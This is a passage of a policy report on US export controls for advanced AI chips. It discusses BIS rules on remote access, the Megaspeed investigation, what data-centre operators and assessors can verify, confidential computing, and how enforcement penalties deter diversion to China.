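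BIS has a reasonable answer for much of it. The export regulations already define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and an operator that starts serving a barred company has arguably changed both. The rule also restricts shipments by suppliers who know how the chips will be used, a long-established kind of export control. BIS has a weaker case for asking an operator to get a licence just to continue a service it already provides. WilmerHale could not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

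The Remote Access Security Act had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Until Congress or a court settles the matter, an operator that BIS tries to penalise can argue that the agency exceeded its powers.

Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now says this requirement has always covered chips in third countries if such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

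The National Law Review calls this retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. The objection seems fair, given what BIS had advised about cloud computing. The older requirement also has no 12 million threshold. A small data centre with 400 H100s could therefore be in breach if it rented 300 of them to a Chinese company, even though that is well below the new limit.

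### What exporters must certify for China

Chinese companies can also apply to receive some chips directly. The January 2026 rule for the H200 and similar chips requires the exporter to certify that the recipient screens remote users. The exporter must also describe the recipient's know-your-customer procedures and physical security to BIS. The application must say that the site will manage and limit the computing services it offers customers, including for training and running AI models.

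The exporter has to list remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. An auditor can start by comparing this list with the accounts on the machines. However, the exporter compiles the list when applying, so it can miss customers who sign up after the chips arrive. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but it does not commit to visiting the site.

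An independent laboratory tests samples of the chips before shipment. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in any party to the deal. The laboratory chooses the samples itself and takes measurements including computing performance, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections to other chips. These tests can catch an exporter that labels a more powerful chip as an H200.

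The test measures the chip's performance before any customer has used it, so it provides no evidence about later use. The results would be the same for an H200 used by a hospital and one used by a weapons laboratory. BIS can judge from the chip's performance how much harm misuse could do, but only evidence from the data centre can show whether anyone is misusing it.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose imports did not match Nvidia's catalogue, shows how little a site visit can reveal about customers. The company denies wrongdoing, and US prosecutors had announced no charges against it by late November 2026.

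#### Who owns it?

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company according to its business filings, which Reuters describes in *What is Megaspeed?* (Khaleej Times, 2026). It began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. Swiftdata, another Singaporean company, now owns all of it. The two companies list the same two officers, both citizens of Singapore. An operator or supplier that checked only these filings would find no Chinese parent.

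Other reporting suggests reasons to keep investigating Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that traced Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. Bloomberg reported, according to Thairath Online, that Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and did not explain how it paid for its large purchases from Nvidia. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. A Chinese company might have provided the money, but so might an ordinary lender or a customer paying in advance.

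The filings also make it hard to tell who ran the company. Alice Huang reportedly stepped down as managing director in late 2023, but US officials describe her as the chief executive they interviewed in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left her executive role that August, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*. The filings do not list her as an officer, so KYC checks on the listed officers would have missed her.

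#### What the visits could settle

According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement does not include the agents' findings.

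Nvidia said its own visits confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs were "where they are supposed to be", and later that it had identified "substantially" all of them. But its teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in Megaspeed's data centres, although Blackwells made up more than half of Megaspeed's imports, according to a Bloomberg story that MEXC reposted. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the chips stored there accounted for the rest of the Blackwells.

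The *New York Times* article *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* also reports that US workers found some of Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at a technology park in Malaysia. The unopened boxes could mean that construction was running late, or that Megaspeed bought the chips for someone else.

Even a complete count would not have settled the other suspicion, that Megaspeed secretly gave Chinese companies access to chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. To check that, an investigator would need Megaspeed's contracts, payment records and session logs, and would then have to find out who owned each customer. Nvidia's records of its sales to Megaspeed don't identify those customers. In June 2025 it was also unclear whether renting the chips to a Chinese company was illegal, so even if the agents had found Chinese customers, they might not have known whether Megaspeed had broken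 the rules.

#### November 2026

The case became a political scandal after reports of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November and later returned to the job. CNN reported that US officials disagreed about evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. BIS relies on suppliers to judge foreign data centres, and personal ties to a customer would make anyone's judgement harder to trust, although this does not show that the relationship affected Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed.

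On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List, according to Revell (2026) in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would have little effect because it left out a provision covering foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will now presume that licences to supply Megaspeed should be denied. This reply is convincing for the most powerful chips but less so for weaker ones.

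The next day, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law. He added that the authorities had earlier investigated Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis for prosecution (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026)). Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation. Their findings may help if the lawyers can examine customer records freely, but the company will presumably decide what to publish.

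### What the operator cannot see

#### Resale

Operators often rent chips to cloud companies that rent them out again. Suppose eight of these resellers each rent 1,000 H100s at the same site, and a Chinese company rents 100 from each of them, using a different subsidiary each time. The Chinese company is renting 800 chips in total, which is above the threshold, but each reseller sees only the 100 it rents out and the operator sees only the resellers.

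The operator could forbid resale or require each reseller to give it a list of its customers. If it required lists, it would have to compare them all for shared owners, addresses and payment accounts. Resellers may resist, because the operator could use the lists to approach their customers directly. An outside assessor could compare the lists without showing the operator the names.

#### Confidential customers

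Customers have good reasons to keep their work private. A drug company does not want rivals to know which molecules it is studying, and an AI company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its training methods. Contracts usually forbid an operator to read a customer's data or share it. If a foreign government could look through all their data, many lawful customers would use other data centres.

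An assessor can check most KYC evidence, such as the ownership file, the contract and the billing records, without opening the customer's data. For a sensitive project, she could read the project description on site, take no copies and report only whether the use matches the approval. BIS would then have to trust her judgement, which makes her independence more important.

#### Personal data

Access logs name people, and ownership files may contain passports and home addresses. Data-protection laws in Europe, the UAE and Saudi Arabia restrict sending such information abroad. Under the European rules, a foreign authority's demand does not usually justify a transfer by itself. The US could therefore demand records that an operator may not lawfully export.

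These laws protect people more than companies, so they should not prevent an operator from reporting that a Shenzhen company controls its customer. The operator could replace the names in user logs with code numbers and keep the key in the host country. BIS could then search for suspicious patterns and ask the host government to identify a particular user. The two governments should agree on this procedure before an investigation starts, because negotiating it afterwards would give a suspect time to delete files.

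#### Encrypted work

Customers normally encrypt their data on the way to the data centre and in storage. The operator can see when they connect, from which address and how much data they send, but not what the data contains. On an ordinary server, however, someone with enough control over the machine could read the data during the computation. The two main technical checks are therefore to infer the kind of work from outside and to have the machine prove which program it is running.

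### Classifying workloads from outside

Workload classification means guessing what a customer is doing from signals such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. When a customer trains a large model, thousands of chips repeat the same step together and exchange results after each one, so power use and traffic rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Activity depends more on how many people are asking questions when the customer is running a finished model for the public.

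An operator would train a classifier on the signals from jobs whose purpose it knows, then apply the classifier to new jobs. In 2022, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released monitoring records from labelled jobs on a university cluster so that others could develop such classifiers. The cluster's users had no reason to disguise their work, so good results there would be weak evidence that a classifier could detect a smuggler's jobs. No results appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026 from a commercial AI data centre whose customers were trying to fool the classifier.

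Even an accurate classifier can produce too many false alarms. Suppose customers run 10,000 jobs in a month, of which ten are prohibited. The classifier catches 95% of the prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones:

Correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only about one alarm in 54 would be correct. An operator could reduce the work by examining only the largest jobs, which are the most likely to matter. But a customer could respond by splitting a large job, adding pointless calculations to hide its rhythm, or running two kinds of work at once.

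Classification also cannot reveal a customer's intent. A model that summarises medical papers and one that summarises intercepted messages may use identical chips in identical ways. The technique is better suited to narrower questions, such as whether a customer that claimed to run only a recommender system is training something else. Even this check might fail, since some modern recommender systems resemble language models. An alarm should lead to questions for the customer, not an automatic finding of a breach.

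### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. The processor keeps the customer's program and data in an isolated area and encrypts what leaves it, so even the operator's administrators cannot read them. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU to support this.

Confidential computing can make oversight harder. In its confidential mode, the H100 turns off the performance counters that a classifier might use, because they could leak information about the customer's work. The operator can still measure power and network traffic from outside.

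It can also help through a process called attestation, which works like Nvidia's integrity check except that the processor also signs a digital fingerprint of the customer's software. A verifier can compare this fingerprint with that of an approved program and learn, without seeing the customer's data, that the program started. The evidence is strongest if the program has only one purpose. If a customer runs general training software, the fingerprint will be the same whether the software trains a translation model or a weapons model. The approved program would have to record something more specific, such as the size of the model or the total computation, and sign that too.

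The slowdown from confidential mode depends on the task. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2025 that it reduced an H100's output by 4 to 8% when the chip ran language models, and by less for larger batches. Researchers at the University of Southern California found in 2025 that each training step on four GPUs in confidential mode took eight times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case, because the chips had to encrypt everything they exchanged. Training a large model at those speeds would be impractical. Nvidia says its Blackwell chips run almost as fast in confidential mode as without it, but independent measurements from large training clusters would be more persuasive.

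Security is a greater worry at a foreign site, where the party under suspicion may own the building. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail, which reads signals between a server's main processor and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel processors and used them to forge attestations. They also showed that an attacker could undermine the protection of Nvidia GPUs attached to these servers. Outside hackers rarely have the physical access this attack requires, but a dishonest operator always does.

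An assessor could reduce this risk by sealing a random selection of servers and inspecting their memory slots for added equipment. BIS could try this method first on customers that claim the recommender exception, because they run a relatively narrow kind of program and are asking for unlimited computing power based on a promise about how they will use it.

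## What happens when a check finds a breach

Suppose a consultant at a Gulf data centre discovers that an approved customer has been reselling time on 300 GB300s to a company in Shenzhen. At about 60,000 TPP each, the chips provide 18 million TPP, 50% more than BIS's limit. The consultant can document the breach, but she cannot stop a shipment or fine anyone. Her finding has to reach officials who can and who are willing to act on it.

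### From the finding to a decision

The finding would probably lead to these steps:

1. The consultant copies the logs, bills and contract, and tells the operator what she has found.
2. The operator closes the account, preserves the evidence and works out who approved the customer.
3. The consultant or the operator informs BIS.
4. BIS asks the chip supplier for sales records and the host government for a visit.
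5. BIS settles the matter with the operator, penalises it or refers the case to the Justice Department.
6. The two governments agree on what the operator must do before it receives more chips.

Outsiders have to infer most of this sequence because the licence conditions and consultants' contracts are unpublished. Outsiders also cannot tell how many days an operator has to report a breach, or whether the host government is told first. BIS has a public procedure for companies that report their own violations, and treats these reports as a reason for a lighter penalty.

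Only severe final decisions become public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes additions to the Entity List as final rules, such as *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), and prosecutors eventually unseal their charges. A correction plan, a warning letter or a refused licence can stay private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a site with no breaches from one whose breaches officials settled privately.

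The steps between a check and enforcement can take a long time. US Commerce Department agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, but the department didn't add the company to the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months later.

### The available responses

The times below are rough estimates.

| Response | Who decides | When the operator feels it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | BIS and the operator | Days or weeks | Usually not |
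| Halt to shipments | The supplier or BIS | When the next delivery is due | Not necessarily |
| Licence revocation | BIS | When the next delivery is due | Usually not |
| Removal from the UAE list | BIS, by amending the list | When the change takes effect | Yes |
| Entity List designation | A committee of several departments | On publication, after weeks or months of preparation | Yes |
| Fine | BIS or a court | Often years | Usually |
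| Prosecution | The Justice Department | Often years | Once unsealed |
| Loss of software support | The supplier, or BIS through export rules | Months | Not necessarily |

A correction plan suits a careless operator. The plan might require the operator to end the reseller's contract, trace the owners of every other reseller's customers and let the consultant test a new sample within 30 days. Such a plan is too weak for an operator that knew about the Shenzhen company, because the operator loses only business it should never have had.

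The supplier can halt shipments without waiting for the government, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. This may not stop every delivery, because a buyer can sometimes still get chips from server makers and resellers. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* cites Malaysian trade records from November 2025 that showed Megaspeed had imported at least 17,544 GB300s, though it is unclear when these chips arrived or who sold them.

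BIS can also stop particular shipments. According to the National Law Review, the November 2026 rule allows it to require a licence by telling an exporter that certain chips present an unacceptable risk of prohibited remote access. This may be the quickest legal tool against G42, because a company's place on the UAE list does not exempt its suppliers from that rule.

BIS may revoke a licence without notice, but this affects only chips not yet shipped. G42 no longer needs licences for new chips, so BIS would have to remove it from the list instead. The July 2026 UAE rule sets out no procedure for removal, but BIS can change export rules quickly because they are exempt from the usual public comment period and delay. The UAE rule took effect four days before the Federal Register published it.

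An Entity List designation can be broader, but it may miss a company's subsidiaries. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule for a year that November. The suspension followed trade talks in which China agreed to suspend its own restrictions on rare earths, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The suspension now runs until January 2027, so for now BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict.

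Administrative fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. The Malaysian records valued the GB300s at about $787 million, or $45,000 each. If BIS treated the 300 resold chips as one transaction, the maximum fine would be:

300 × $45,000 × 2 = $27 million

A large operator could easily afford the fine, and BIS may struggle to collect it from a foreign company with no American assets. However, BIS can cut the company off from American goods. To prevent an imminent violation, it can do so for up to 180 days without first holding a hearing, and then renew the order.

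Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove their case and get the defendant into court. One of the three men charged in *United States v. Liaw* has still not appeared.

Losing software support would punish an operator slowly. The chips would keep running, but the operator would stop receiving fixes and might eventually be unable to run new models. It could get around this by getting updates through another company, since much of Nvidia's software is free to download. Withholding security fixes would also make the site easier to hack, which is a poor outcome if the site holds an American company's model weights.

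### Why leverage falls once the chips are installed

Before the chips are delivered, the US government can block their export. Afterwards, it needs cooperation from the operator, the host government or the supplier. Nvidia says its GPUs have no remote kill switch, so US officials cannot shut down a data centre in Abu Dhabi from Washington. When the Gulf deals were announced in May 2025, Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, asked in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* how much control the US would have over chips "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert".

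The November rule gives BIS more legal control over installed chips, because an operator needs authorisation if it starts using them to serve barred companies above the limit. But if the operator ignores the rule, BIS still has to punish it mainly by withholding something else.

When chips are delivered in stages, the exporting government can respond to a breach by withholding later shipments. The US government has staged deliveries to the UAE, but apparently not mainly to enforce security. Its first permits in 2025 were for American operators and excluded G42, which was to receive 20% of the chips in later rounds. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, those rounds would depend on how the UAE's investments in the United States unfolded. An operator with poor security could therefore receive every shipment if its government kept investing.

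When BIS approved chips for G42 itself in November 2025, it licensed only a small part of what the company planned to use. This gave BIS a good opportunity to inspect the first batch before licensing the next. The July 2026 rule removed much of that advantage because it sets no limit on how many chips G42 may buy before its approval expires in April 2027.

BIS could divide large orders into batches and release each one only after an assessor had counted the previous batch and checked its users. The batches would have to be far enough apart for the assessor to finish. Operators would dislike the wait because chips age quickly, and the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, wants a standard timeline between approval and delivery for that reason. BIS could still offer one if it fixed the dates of both the checks and the deliveries in advance, and delayed a delivery only when the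 operator failed a check.

### When does the threat deter?

An operator that cares only about money will comply if:

p × L > G

Here *p* is the chance that the US government detects the breach and punishes it, *L* is what the operator loses if punished, and *G* is what the operator gains from the breach.

In an illustrative case, an operator expects ten deliveries, each worth $1 billion more to it than the price it pays. It could gain $300 million by secretly serving a barred company, with a 50% chance of being caught. If caught, it would lose all remaining deliveries.

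If the US government punishes 80% of the breaches it detects, *p* is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If it punishes only 10%, because it does not want to offend a partner, *p* falls to 5%.

| Deliveries received | Value of remaining deliveries | Expected loss if p = 40% | Expected loss if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 billion | $3.6 billion | $450 million |
| 3 | $7 billion | $2.8 billion | $350 million |
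| 4 | $6 billion | $2.4 billion | $300 million |
| 9 | $1 billion | $400 million | $50 million |
| 10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A government that usually punishes breaches can deter this operator until the last delivery arrives. A government that is reluctant to punish can deter it only until the fourth delivery, after which the operator's expected loss from a breach no longer exceeds the $300 million gain. Better inspections would help only a little, because even if inspectors caught every breach, a 10% chance of punishment would stop deterring the operator after the seventh delivery.

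In reality, the loss would not fall to zero, because the operator will need replacement chips after three to five years. But the gain may also rise as the site grows, since an operator with more chips can sell more computing power to barred customers.

#### Reluctance to punish a partner

An Emirati operator may reasonably doubt that the US government would carry out its biggest threat, cutting off the UAE, because doing so would also hurt American companies and put the promised investment at risk.

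According to a Politico investigation, summarised in Russian by Mail.ru, US Commerce Department staff advised in 2025 against easing controls on the UAE because this could make it easier for China to obtain sensitive technology. They also reportedly warned that outsiders could have gained access to unprotected systems on which G42 relied. Senior officials, including Kessler, reportedly ignored the advice. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the officials may have had other evidence. But if they discounted a warning before approving G42, they might also discount a later warning about a breach.

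Business ties between Emirati investors and the Trump family make decisions about how to respond to a breach harder to trust. Mail.ru reports that a company backed by G42's chairman bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump, for $500 million shortly before the 2025 inauguration. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The deals don't prove that money influenced the chip rules, but either one would give outsiders a reason to doubt a decision to excuse G42.

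The Megaspeed case is weaker evidence because it involves a company in Singapore and an American supplier. After Nvidia's general counsel contacted Kessler in 2025, BIS staff reportedly had to send requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first. Other agencies proposed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department did not act on the proposal for months, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. The Justice Department had asked BIS to pause its work before taking over the case, and such a pause could be an ordinary way to protect a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department says it followed regulations, and the reporting did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the pause.

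A smaller penalty might work better because officials would be more willing to use it. Suppose the US government would cancel all remaining deliveries in only 10% of detected cases, but would cancel a single delivery in 90%. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss from the smaller penalty is:

0.5 × 0.9 × $1 billion = $450 million

After the first delivery, the expected loss from the smaller penalty equals the expected loss from the threat to cancel everything. After the second, the smaller penalty deters breaches more than that threat does, and it continues to deter them until no deliveries remain.

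### The New Lines Institute's two-tier proposal

The New Lines Institute proposes adjusting chip exports to the UAE according to the "frequency and timing" of diversions. To judge frequency, American officials would consider how many chips the UAE buys and how often they suspect diversion to an adversary such as China.

Officials would assess the threat regularly and early enough for Emirati authorities to respond. They would distinguish diversions of American chips from lawful Emirati deals with China over older technology, so that ordinary trade would not count as a breach. The institute also wants the UAE to report on the status of its chips from one shipment to the next and to accept location trackers.

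The proposal would help with both parts of *p*. Regular reports and trackers would raise the chance of detection, and a gradual reduction in shipments would be easier for officials to impose than a complete ban. But the institute sets no thresholds, so officials could still decide that a particular diversion did not matter.

The size of the reduction is just as important. In the illustrative example, suppose officials agree to cut the next delivery by 20% after a diversion, and *p* is 40%:

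0.4 × $200 million = $80 million

That is far less than the $300 million gain. To deter the operator, the cut would have to cost it more than $750 million ($300 million ÷ 0.4), or three-quarters of the next delivery.

The institute's use of *suspected* diversions creates another problem, because an honest operator could also lose chips. If *q* is the chance of punishing an operator that has done nothing wrong, the condition becomes:

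(p − q) × L > G

With *p* at 40% and *q* at 10%, the operator would have to lose more than $1 billion, the value of the entire next delivery. Acting on weak suspicions might raise *p*, but it would deter less if it raised *q* by more. BIS could delay a delivery on suspicion while it investigates, and cancel it only if it confirms the breach.

Counting diversions would also treat the loss of ten chips the same as the loss of 10,000. It would be better to count the missing computing power and give more weight to the newest chips, which would be the most useful to China. A workable rule might delay the next batch of chips if 0.1% of a site's TPP is missing without explanation, and cancel it if 1% is. BIS would have to choose these thresholds before it found a breach, when it didn't yet know which company they would affect.

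### Should the conditions and reports be public?

The Middle East Institute wants the Commerce Department to publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 and Humain. It argues that this would give chipmakers and data-centre operators enough certainty to invest, and would hold all trusted partners to the same standards. Other countries could then prepare to meet those standards before asking for chips. The current process gives them little guidance. The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls Emirati companies' route onto the approved list "undefined".

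There are good reasons to keep some details secret besides keeping them from intruders. An operator that knew exactly how large a discrepancy would trigger an investigation could keep its violations just below that level. Audit reports may reveal a customer's plans or show a rival how much spare capacity the operator has. Congress recognised part of this concern in the Export Control Reform Act, which generally protects licence information that companies supply in confidence.

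Secrecy can help negotiations too. A host government might privately accept inspections that would look humiliating if they became public. But it could also use secrecy to hide that it had negotiated weaker conditions than its neighbour.

These arguments apply much more strongly to audit reports than to the basic requirements. An intruder learns almost nothing from a rule that an operator must count its chips twice a year or report a missing chip within five days. BIS could publish such rules and keep site plans, customer names and detection methods confidential.

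For audits, BIS could publish each year how many sites assessors visited, how many serious problems they found, how long operators took to fix them and how often BIS withheld chips. This would make it harder for officials to quietly overlook a breach, which should raise *p*. It could also tempt them to classify serious problems as minor, so an inspector general should check a sample of the classifications.

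### What legislators and auditors can see

Members of Congress can see more than the public. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the chair or the most senior minority member of a relevant committee can request information that BIS obtained under the export rules. The committee must generally keep confidential company information secret unless it decides that secrecy would harm the national interest.

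Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power (probably this one) to demand information in July 2026, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Her demand concerned the failure to enforce controls on chips for China, but a senator could use the same power to request G42's licence conditions.

The Government Accountability Office and the Commerce Department's inspector general can examine how BIS handles its cases. In the inspector general's recent audits of end-use checks, auditors opened individual files and found that some visits had never happened. Auditors could also ask whether BIS received every report that G42 owed it and what officials did about each problem. They would find it much harder to examine evidence that stayed in Abu Dhabi. If BIS lets a consultant keep the access logs and submit only a summary,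 Congress and the auditors might never see the logs.

No congressional committee or inspector general appears to have announced a formal inquiry in 2026 devoted to the Gulf approvals. The closest step was Warren's call in July for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the UAE rule and its risks to national security. The administration has publicly defended the rule by saying that the UAE is a major defence partner and has committed to protecting sensitive technology. That explains why BIS trusts the Emirati government, but it gives no evidence of how well G42 has met its licence conditions.

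Other demands concerned chips for China. On 11 November 2026, senators asked the White House and the Commerce and State Departments to preserve their records on Nvidia exports and Megaspeed, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They also asked for a briefing and for written confirmation by 17 November. That day the Commerce and Justice Departments issued their joint statement on Megaspeed, in which they gave the main dates of the investigation and defended the Commerce Department's work.

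Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick separately, saying that several departments had supported restricting Megaspeed for months while his department delayed, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond, but it put Megaspeed on the Entity List eight days after her letter. Congressional pressure may have contributed, though press coverage and the scandal at Nvidia were also pushing the department to act.
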